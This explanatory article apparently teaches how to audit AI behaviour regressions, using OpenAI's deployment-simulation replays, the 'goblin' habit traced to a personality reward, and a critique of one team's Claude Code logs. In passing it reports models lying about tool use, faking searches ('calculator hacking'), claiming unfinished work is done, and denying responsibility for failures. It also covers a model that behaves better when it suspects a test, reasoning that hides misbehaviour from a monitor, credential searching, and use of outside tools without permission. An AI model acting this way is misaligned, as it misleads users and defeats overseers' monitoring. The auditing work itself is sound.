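| Change | Reached users | What should happen if it is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | March 10–14, in stages | The rate rises in every product, in step with exposure |
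| Instruction to keep replies short | March 12, desktop app only | The rate rises in the desktop app but not in the terminal |
| New search tool | March 12, all products | The rate rises only in turns that use the tool |
| New default setting | March 16 | Ruled out, because it came too late |

Writing the predictions first matters because someone who has already seen a rise in the desktop app can easily explain how almost any of these changes could have caused it.

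### Comparing affected with unaffected traffic

The instruction to keep replies short reached only the desktop app, so the terminal can show what would have happened without it. The auditor measures the change in each and subtracts one from the other, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop app, with the instruction | 1.0% | 3.0% | +2.0 points |
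| Terminal, without it | 0.8% | 1.3% | +0.5 points |
| **Difference** | | | **+1.5 points** |

The rate rose by half a point even where the instruction was absent, so the instruction might explain the remaining 1.5 points. If each of the four rates comes from 10,000 independent turns, the 95% interval for that remainder is about 1.0 to 2.0 points.

The method assumes that without the instruction both products' rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. No log can confirm this, but the auditor can look at earlier months. If the two rates usually rose and fell together, the assumption is plausible. If the desktop app's rate was already climbing faster, the 1.5 points may only continue that trend. The result also depends on whether the background change adds to a rate or multiplies it. The terminal's rate grew by a factor of 1.625. The same growth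 would have taken the desktop app from 1.0% to about 1.6%, leaving 1.4 points to explain instead of 1.5. The two answers can differ much more if the starting rates are far apart.

Unaffected traffic can be hard to find. A new model may serve both products, or the developer may train it on conversations from the affected one. The effect then also reaches the comparison group, so the subtraction removes part of the effect the auditor wanted to measure.

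### Holding back a random group

A developer can get much better evidence by choosing some users at random and leaving them on the old version for a few weeks. Both groups then use the assistant through the same news and holidays, and differences between individual users tend to average out. The developer should assign each user to one version, instead of assigning each turn separately. Otherwise one conversation could contain replies from both versions, and a bad reply from one version could influence later replies from the other.

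The group has to be large enough to detect a change in how often the behaviour occurs. By the power formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 takes about 235,000 independent turns in each group. If a product handles a million turns a day and the developer holds back 1% of them, the smaller group will take about 24 days to reach that size.

The developer also has to count the unwanted behaviour itself. OpenAI tested the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o against a comparison group, but it compared ratings and usage, and the flattering version did well on both. Counting flattering replies in the two groups could have revealed the problem before launch.

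A held-back group tests a release as a whole. If the release contained a new model and a new system prompt, the developer learns only that one of them, or the two together, caused the change. Separating their effects requires more groups or a different kind of test. If an auditor arrives after the release, the developer may already have moved everyone to the new version.

### Removing one prompt line at a time

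If a developer suspects the system prompt, they can do an *ablation*: run the assistant many times with the full prompt, repeat the runs with one line removed at a time, and see which removal makes the behaviour less common. xAI did this after the Grok update and named three lines in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Anthropic also used ablation when it investigated Claude Code in April 2026.

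Removing single lines can miss a cause if two lines have the same effect. In an invented test:

| Prompt | Rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 6% |
| Without line A | 6% |
| Without line B | 6% |
| Without either line | 1% |

If two lines in a prompt can each produce the behaviour alone, removing them one at a time won't stop it, and the auditor may wrongly rule out both. To catch this, the auditor can start from a minimal prompt and add one line at a time. Some lines may produce the behaviour only in combination. A 40-line prompt has 780 pairs of lines, so it makes sense to begin with lines that plausibly relate to the behaviour.

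If none of the 40 lines matters and the auditor uses the usual 5% threshold, about two will still appear to have an effect by chance. The auditor should retest those lines on conversations that weren't used in the original search.

### Replaying the same conversations

In a *replay*, the auditor gives stored conversation openings to a chosen model and examines its new replies. Two versions can therefore answer exactly the same users, which removes any difference in who was using the assistant or what they wanted. The auditor can also combine parts that never ran together in real use. Here is an invented replay of a release that changed both the model and the system prompt:

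| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| New model | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The new model raises the rate by 1.9 percentage points with either prompt, while the new prompt raises it by only 0.1 points with either model. If the rate had been 1% in every case except the new model with the new prompt, the combination would have been responsible. OpenAI suspected a similar interaction in the GPT‑4o update, where several changes had each looked beneficial alone.

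OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a large version of this method, called Deployment Simulation. Its main purpose is to forecast how a new model will behave before release. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Draw user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including the user's message, and discard everything after it.
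2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Add any important ones to the list of known behaviours, freeze the grader's instructions for each, and calculate the rates. These are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

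The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, and most of the others involved some form of dishonesty. The conversations had no file attachments and came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

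OpenAI writes in its summary that it preregistered the GPT‑5.4 forecasts, meaning that it filed them before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on March 6, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed a new set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, both of which had made their method look better against the simpler forecasts than it was.

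#### How accurate the forecasts were

For content behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, built from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54% of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy would run from 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent. Across all the tracked behaviours that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

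The simulation did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT‑5.4 would behave exactly as GPT‑5.2 had. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. That is encouraging for finding regressions, which are large changes by definition. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot, so a developer can't trust the simulation only for those.

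Individual forecasts ranged from excellent to useless. These are rates per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2, real use | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would fall by about half or more. It was wrong about fabricated facts, and its worst error was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, at about 21 times the forecast rate.

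Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT‑5.1. In a passage that Jayjader quotes on a forum, OpenAI attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT‑5.1 replies would have revealed the behaviour before release, even though the conversations came from GPT‑5, which didn't do it. They rightly call this limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

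#### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the openings are out of date, or because the conditions differ from those of the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT‑5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations as well as from GPT‑5.2's:

- **Conditions:** GPT‑5.4's replies to its own openings should match its real behaviour, so any gap comes from the simulation.
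- **Openings:** any difference between its replies to its own openings and to GPT‑5.2's comes from the change in conversations.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated conditions and the real product's. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating replies through different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. Their result is also encouraging for anyone using replay to find a cause, because openings from an older model seem to do fairly little harm.

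An auditor should therefore replay the old model too, and compare the two replays. Suppose a simulation halves the rate of some behaviour for both models. The old model shows it in 2% of real turns but 1% of replayed ones, and the new model shows it in 2% of replayed turns. Comparing the new replay with the old real traffic would suggest that nothing had changed, while comparing the two replays would correctly show that the rate had doubled. This correction fails if the simulation affects the two models differently.

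Each replay also covers only one reply, so a habit that builds up over several exchanges may not appear. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

#### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder for an agent, because files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees. It gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the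 extra material, the model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay in which GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Astra each completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. OpenAI notes that this design avoids the confounding that affects comparisons of real usage. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, though Astra received more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords and keys.

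This improvement may be overstated for two reasons. First, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models, and this suspicion might have made Astra behave better. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced such suspicions, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Second, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and the system card reports elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain some of the fall.

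#### A version for outsiders

Most researchers have no access to a company's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

The old conversations were surprisingly useful. For GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT‑5.1's replies at about the rate seen in real use. Some errors were much larger than average, however, and Sheahan and Carroll needed a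 range of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of the predictions.

WildChat works poorly for agentic behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work was done, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. These six are among the behaviours an auditor of a coding assistant most wants to measure.

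Outsiders would also have less access than these researchers did. They usually can't see a model's reasoning, although hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models through OpenAI's full safety software, so their results describe the deployed system. An outsider who uses the API may get a different system prompt and different safeguards. Outsiders can still replay the same openings with two dated versions of a model, if the older one is still available. A difference would suggest that the model is responsible, but finding none would not rule out a cause elsewhere in the product.

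### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Replay can show that a new model is responsible, but not what in its training caused the behaviour. OpenAI's investigation of the word "goblin" also identified the cause in training.

The first count, in November 2025, showed the increases mentioned earlier, 175% for "goblin" and 52% for "gremlin". OpenAI says the level didn't look especially alarming at the time, but readers can't judge this because its text gives no absolute rate. If the habit began before the launch of GPT‑5.1, as OpenAI thinks possible, the earlier replies already contained some of it and the percentages understate the total rise.

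GPT‑5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions were. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for a playful mentor who would puncture pretension with humorous language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives:

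- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it (26.7 / 0.342). OpenAI reasoned that a trend spreading from the internet would have appeared more evenly. This is a good argument against a general trend, but it doesn't prove that the personality caused the whole difference, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

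OpenAI then examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. With help from its coding agent Codex, OpenAI compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The interests of Nerdy's users can't explain this, because the replies in each comparison answered the same task. The creature replies may also have been more playful in other ways, but training would have encouraged the creature words along with the other playfulness.

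The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The model had learned the habit with the prompt and also used it in responses without the prompt.

This is an extreme case of the problem of finding unaffected traffic. An auditor might reasonably have used the other personalities as a comparison group and checked whether mentions grew faster with Nerdy. If real use followed the pattern seen in training, mentions would have grown at nearly the same pace in both groups, and the auditor would have wrongly ruled out the reward that was causing the growth in both.

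OpenAI describes how later training could spread the habit further. Developers often use a model's own replies as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate chosen text. If some rewarded replies mention goblins, some of the examples will too, and the next model will mention goblins more often. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5.

The combined evidence that the Nerdy reward was responsible is strong, though OpenAI says only that it "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training. Repeating the training with only that reward removed would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI's account includes no such experiment. The evidence is weaker for the original rise in November than for the later one, because OpenAI connected the habit with Nerdy only after GPT‑5.4.

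### Checking that a repair worked

A drop in complaints is poor evidence that the repair worked, since users may have given up complaining or left. The auditor should rerun the frozen counter on a new random sample, drawn the same way as before, and recheck the counter's error rates in case the repair has changed how the assistant words its replies.

It helps to decide beforehand what result would count as success. Suppose the old rate was 1%, the regression raised it to 3%, and 2,000 independent turns after the repair give 1.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9–1.9%. The repair has clearly helped, but the rate may be back to normal or still nearly double what it was. Developers also tend to act when a problem looks worst, and an unusually bad week is often followed by a better one whatever they do. If the behaviour is harmless enough, leaving a small random group without the repair for a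 few days would show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Investigators can also predict how far the rate should fall when they remove a suspected cause. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its users had then seen goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions should have dropped by about 66%. A much smaller drop would have meant that those users still saw more goblins than others did, even under another personality. OpenAI reports that mentions fell and attributes this to the withdrawal, but gives no figure that can be compared with the predicted 66%.

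#### The same behaviour in other words

The frozen counter can miss a behaviour that survives in a new form. OpenAI searched further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A repair aimed only at goblins and gremlins could have left the others in place, and the original count would still have made it look completely successful. Stellman had the same worry when he replaced his ban on "want me to" with a rule that didn't depend on wording.

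The auditor can look for substitutes by using the excess-vocabulary method described earlier to find words that became more common after the repair. For behaviours that don't depend on particular words, people should read a random sample of replies from the situations that used to provoke the problem.

Repairs can also go too far. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often. Some users then found that ChatGPT never used their names unless they asked, and in December 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a correction. Counting only excessive use of names would have made the first repair look like a success, so the auditor also needs to count the opposite fault. For an assistant that stops too early, the opposite fault is acting without permission. GPT‑6.1 Astra, the less lazy model that OpenAI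 decided not to release, sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, according to the report that Pearl relays.

#### The next release

Withdrawing Nerdy removed the setting in which goblins were most common, but it didn't change what the models had learned. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of its training data, but GPT‑5.5 was already in training by then. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy's responses. An auditor who stopped counting at the end of March would have recorded a successful repair and missed the habit's return soon afterwards.

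OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT‑5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. This hides the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. An auditor could run the same tasks with the instruction and, using this command, without it. If the goblins returned when the instruction was removed, the product would still depend on it, and a later edit to the prompt could accidentally bring them back.

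Where privacy rules allow, a developer can check for this before each release by keeping two sets of conversation openings and replaying them on the new model. One set should come from conversations that provoked the behaviour, because a small number of these can reveal whether the new model still has it. The other should be a recent random sample, because only that can show how often users would encounter the behaviour. OpenAI now runs replays of this kind as part of its release process, and its system card for GPT‑5.6 has separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use. The frozen counter should then run on real conversations for several weeks after the release, since the calculator-hacking forecast shows how far a replay can be from what users later see.

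## A full audit examined: one team's Claude Code logs, January to April 2026

In early April 2026, a user called StellarAccident filed a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub, a code-sharing site where Anthropic takes bug reports. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the user as Stella Laurenzo, the senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The complaint presented an audit by the programmer Ben Vanik, who has his own copy of it at benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The audit covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning, or "thinking", from January 30 to April 1.

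According to the audit, Claude began to think less in February, and users could no longer see this after Anthropic hid the thinking in early March. With less thinking, Claude edited code without studying it, stopped before finishing and denied responsibility for failures. The audit includes enough of its numbers for readers to check many of these conclusions.

Claude did the analysis and wrote the text. Vanik jokes that any mistakes are Anthropic's fault for not letting Claude think. In a closing note, Claude pleads for the return of its ability to think, but it also admits that it can't tell how deeply it is thinking, so the plea isn't evidence of anything.

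### What the audit counted

The audit divides the logs into periods that it calls good, transition, degraded and late:

| Measure | Good: Jan 30–Feb 12 | Transition: Feb 13–Mar 7 | Degraded: Mar 8–23 | Late: Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
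| Self-corrections such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Whole-file rewrites as a share of all changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |

Vanik also wrote a script that Claude Code runs whenever the assistant tries to end its turn. It searches the closing message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "not caused by my". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the assistant to keep working. According to the audit, the script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before.

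### Anthropic's reply and its later findings

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered on GitHub and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the setting the audit blamed only hides thinking from the display and doesn't change how much the model thinks. The setting also keeps the thinking out of transcripts on the user's computer, so Claude might have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking when it analysed them.

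Cherny suggested two other reasons why thinking had become shorter by late February. Claude Code switched to *adaptive thinking*, in which the model determines how long it thinks, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. Anthropic also lowered the default effort setting to medium, but it did so on March 3, too late to explain a fall that happened in February.

In mid-April, Anthropic still described the lower default as a deliberate choice. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied the change was related to a shortage of computing power. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic had listed the change in its public changelog. On April 23, the company published the account of three faults described in earlier sections. A second Fortune (2026) article, published on April 24, says that some users had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses.

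Anthropic explains that it had lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster. The second fault came from an attempt to clear Claude's thinking once in sessions that had been idle. The thinking was instead deleted repeatedly, and Claude gradually lost track of why it was doing things. The third fault was an instruction to keep replies short, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with it, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

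Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but neither its employees' use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The thinking-deletion bug was especially hard to find because an unrelated internal experiment interfered with attempts to reproduce it. A separate change to how Claude Code displays thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A software executive quoted by LeadDev points out that about seven weeks passed between the first fault and the published explanation.

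These are the dates of the changes and how far they overlap with Vanik's logs:

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Overlap with the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking by default | February 9 | Not among the three faults | From the 11th day onwards |
| Medium effort by default | March 3 (Cherny) or March 4 (Anthropic) | April 7 | About four weeks |
| Thinking deleted after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Last seven days |
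| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 | April 20 | None |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the audit's symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim. The dates fit less well. When the audit's "degraded" period ended on March 23, only one of the three faults existed, the lower default effort, and Vanik says he had overridden it. He wrote as "noxa" in the Hacker News discussion of Cherny's reply that Claude was thinking far less even with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking turned off.

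If Vanik used those settings throughout March, neither new default should have affected his main sessions. But subagents made 26% of his requests that month, and another commenter claims that users can't control subagents' effort setting, so the lower default might have affected his work through them. Apart from that possibility, Anthropic's account doesn't explain what happened in most of Vanik's logs, though it does show that Claude Code got worse for many people.

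The late period is a better match, because interrupts roughly doubled and seven of its nine days came after Anthropic had introduced the bug that made Claude forgetful. The bug affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, so how often users encountered it depended on how they worked. Anthropic considered such sessions unusual, but Willison estimates that he spends more time prompting in them than in recently started ones. Vanik's audit doesn't report how many of his sessions had been idle that long, and the display change that suppressed the bug may have protected some of them.

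### The decline began before March

The weekly figures for files read per edit give a much earlier date than March 8:

| Week beginning | Jan 26 | Feb 2 | Feb 9 | Feb 16 | Feb 23 | Mar 2 | Mar 9 | Mar 16 | Mar 23 | Mar 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 21.8 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The biggest drop in the ratio, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened before Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default, but it probably means very little. The logs start on Friday, January 30, so the first "week" is a single weekend. Since the average for the whole good period was 6.6, that weekend probably contained no more than a few dozen edits. Someone who spent it mostly asking questions about existing code could easily have produced a ratio of 21.8.

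Excluding the opening weekend, the ratio halved from 6.3 to 3.2 by the week of February 23, then halved again to 1.6 by the end of the log. The first halving came before any of the three faults that Anthropic confirmed. A simple change-point search on the logarithms of the weekly ratios puts the best single split at the week of February 16, with or without the opening weekend.

The audit says the decline began in mid-February, but its summary compares behaviour before and after March 8, the day it says someone independently reported the problem. Anthropic was hiding more than half of the thinking blocks that day. The good period also ends on February 12, the date in the name of the setting that hides thinking. Both boundaries fit the explanation the audit was testing, so comparing the periods they define is a poor way to find when the decline began.

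The timing makes adaptive thinking a more likely cause than the lower default effort, but the model changed as well. Opus 4.6 reached Claude Code in February, so some of the logs from the good period probably came from an older model. The audit doesn't separate the two models, and Claude calls all of the logs its own in its closing note. Vanik could have calculated reads per edit for each model, then looked for a change within the Opus 4.6 sessions.

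### A small baseline and a much larger workload

The audit reports 72 edits without a recent read in the good period, or 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160. It reports 5,028 such edits in the degraded period, or 33.7%, which implies a total of about 14,900. The good period lasted 14 days and the degraded period 16, so Claude made about 11 times as many edits per day in the degraded period.

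Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If edits were independent, the 95% interval for the good period would be about 4.8–7.6%. Even with a design effect of 10, to allow for similarity between edits in the same session, the interval would widen only to about 1.8–10.6%. The interrupt rate is based on fewer cases, roughly 15 in the good period, but its increase from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls is also too large to dismiss as noise.

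The more serious problem is that the work had changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March, he expanded to five to ten or more sessions at a time, across ten projects. The busiest day was March 7, with 11,721 requests to the model, just before the date the audit treats as the start of the trouble.

This expansion could have changed the counts in several ways:

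- **New code:** a new project contains less existing code to read before each edit.
- **Subagents:** if a subagent reads a file and reports the relevant lines, the main agent may edit that file without opening it. The audit doesn't explain how it treats such cases.
- **Longer runs:** an edit counts as unread if Claude hadn't opened the file in its "recent" tool history. The audit doesn't define "recent", and in a long run Claude may have read the file too early to count.
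- **Supervision:** someone watching ten agents may interrupt them for different reasons from someone working closely with one.

None of this shows that Claude was working well. Vanik says his agents used to run for half an hour but came to need help every minute or two, which is evidence that his work suffered. But we can't tell from the counts whether Claude got worse or was being used in a harder way. A fairer comparison would cover only the two parts of the compiler project that he was already working on in February, but the audit doesn't give reads per edit for each project, although it does list March's requests that way.

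Some of the early logs are also missing. Vanik says that Claude deleted his January logs and that his records went back only to slightly before the decline. The February data must be incomplete too, because the audit lists 5,608 user prompts for that month but only 1,498 requests to the model, and every prompt that Claude answers needs at least one request. The edit counts imply about 16,000 tool calls in the good period alone, more than ten times the requests recorded for all of February.

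This undermines the audit's most dramatic figure, an 80-fold rise in requests from February to March. The audit attributes part of the rise to a larger workload and most of the rest to effort wasted because the assistant had become worse. If most of February's requests are missing, nobody can calculate how much of the rise was wasted effort.

### Estimating thinking that users couldn't see

When Claude Code hides thinking, the local log still contains an encrypted *signature*. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening such a log and finding a 600-character signature and no text. The audit uses the signature's length to estimate how much the model thought. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

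This is a clever way to estimate the length of thinking that the log no longer shows. The audit's own estimates support Cherny on the main point, since they give no sign that hiding the thinking shortened it. The estimated median length was about 560 characters on March 1–5, just before Anthropic began hiding thinking widely, and about 600 after it had hidden all of it. The method assumes that signatures relate to thinking in the same way once the text is hidden, which no one outside Anthropic could check.

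The earlier fall is better established. The median dropped from about 2,200 characters in the first ten days to about 720 in late February. The text was still visible then, so this comparison didn't have to rely on signatures. Cherny didn't dispute the fall and offered the changes to default settings as an explanation.

Total thinking can rise even when the median block gets shorter. If Claude replaced one block of 2,200 characters with four of 600, the median would fall by 73% while the total rose to 2,400. Something like this may have happened in March, since the audit's totals work out to about 49 thinking blocks per 1,000 tool calls up to March 7 and about 107 afterwards. This doesn't prove that Claude thought more, because some early blocks may be missing and totals can't be calculated from medians. But the audit needed to report total thinking per turn before concluding that Claude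 thought less.

The audit also suggests that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy, but its evidence depends on two hours with little data. It cites greater variation in thinking by hour after March 8, when the longest hourly median signature length was 8.8 times the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. The longest median came from 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before March 8.

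The best evidence that too little thinking caused mistakes came from Anthropic. In a later comment, Cherny described five transcripts from another user. All of the requests used high effort, but the model did no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. The turns with deep thinking were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably giving some turns too little and suggested turning it off. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but the person who had sent the transcripts soon reported more bad results. Five transcripts chosen because something went wrong can't show how common the problem was. But they make the audit's general explanation more plausible, although Vanik says he had already turned adaptive thinking off.

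### A script with no record before March 8

The contrast between 173 firings and none is one of the audit's most striking results, but it may only show when Vanik started using the script. The audit doesn't give the installation date or describe running the phrases over the older transcripts. Vanik also added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list was bound to match the period it came from, which is the circularity described earlier.

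The audit's figures contradict its claim that Claude never behaved this way during the good period and that the script was therefore unnecessary. A separate row in its summary counts six occasions before March 8 on which Vanik had to correct Claude for avoiding responsibility, and 13 afterwards. This increase is much smaller than the one from zero to 173.

The totals don't agree either. The five categories of phrase add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, even though the daily counts cover only some of the projects. One example phrase, "natural checkpoint", doesn't match anything in the published script, so Vanik may have changed the list after making the counts. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion, but they suggest nobody checked Claude's tables against the log.

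Some of the phrases can also appear in good replies. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug and Claude replies that it has fixed the existing bug, the script will count the reply as avoiding responsibility. According to the script's instructions, every test passed before Claude touched the code, so any failure must be Claude's fault. But with ten agents working at once, another agent might have caused it. Avoiding responsibility was the largest category, with 73 cases, and the expansion in early March could have made such statements more common and more often true.

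A search of the older logs could have settled much of this. By the audit's count, users sent 3,975 prompts from March 8 to April 1, so the script fired about four times per 100 prompts. At that rate, the 7,348 prompts from February 1 to March 7 would have produced about 320 matches. If the closing replies from those weeks survive, finding no matches in them would be strong evidence of a real change, even though the script's phrases came from later incidents. Finding 200 would show that most of the behaviour was already present.

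### Changes in the user's own words

The audit also searches Vanik's prompts for signs of frustration. It reports a 642% rise in his use of "simplest", a word he associated with Claude choosing the easiest solution over the right one. The rates and the number of words imply about four uses before March 8 and 19 after it. According to the audit, the word was rare before because Claude didn't behave that way. But the audit also reports that Claude itself used "simplest" 2.7 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period, or about 44 times in total, and that this rate rose by only 74% in the degraded period.

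The ratio of positive to negative words in Vanik's prompts fell from 4.4 to 3.0, which the audit calls a collapse in sentiment. Per 1,000 words, positive words fell by about 17% and negative ones rose by about 19%. The negative list includes "wrong", "broken" and "bad", which programmers routinely use to describe faults in code. Someone debugging ten projects may use them more often without being angrier with the assistant.

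Vanik may not have written some of the prompts. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports that model-written messages that look typed can appear when people use Claude Code to start new agent sessions. One of Vanik's projects was a system for coordinating many agents, so such messages could have affected his counts in March more than in February.

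### Another user's logs

A second audit, from an overlapping period, found that Opus 4.6 investigated more than Opus 4.5. In *Opus 4.5 → 4.6*, Samuel Christie (2026) compared 1,900 of his own Claude Code tasks run on Opus 4.5 with 937 run on Opus 4.6, which he used through early access from February 3 to 16. Research rose from 28.3% of tool calls with Opus 4.5 to 35.1% with Opus 4.6, while calls that changed code fell from 27.0% to 17.5%. The share of edits in which the model rewrote its own work also fell, from 18.2% to 11.6%.

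The two audits don't contradict each other. Christie's logs end before Anthropic lowered the default effort, and they cover the weeks in which Vanik's ratio was still 6.3 and 5.2. Christie compared two models, while Vanik tracked his own work as the model, settings and workload all changed. If Opus 4.6 behaved for Vanik as it did for Christie, its arrival should have raised his reads per edit, so something else would have to explain the fall.

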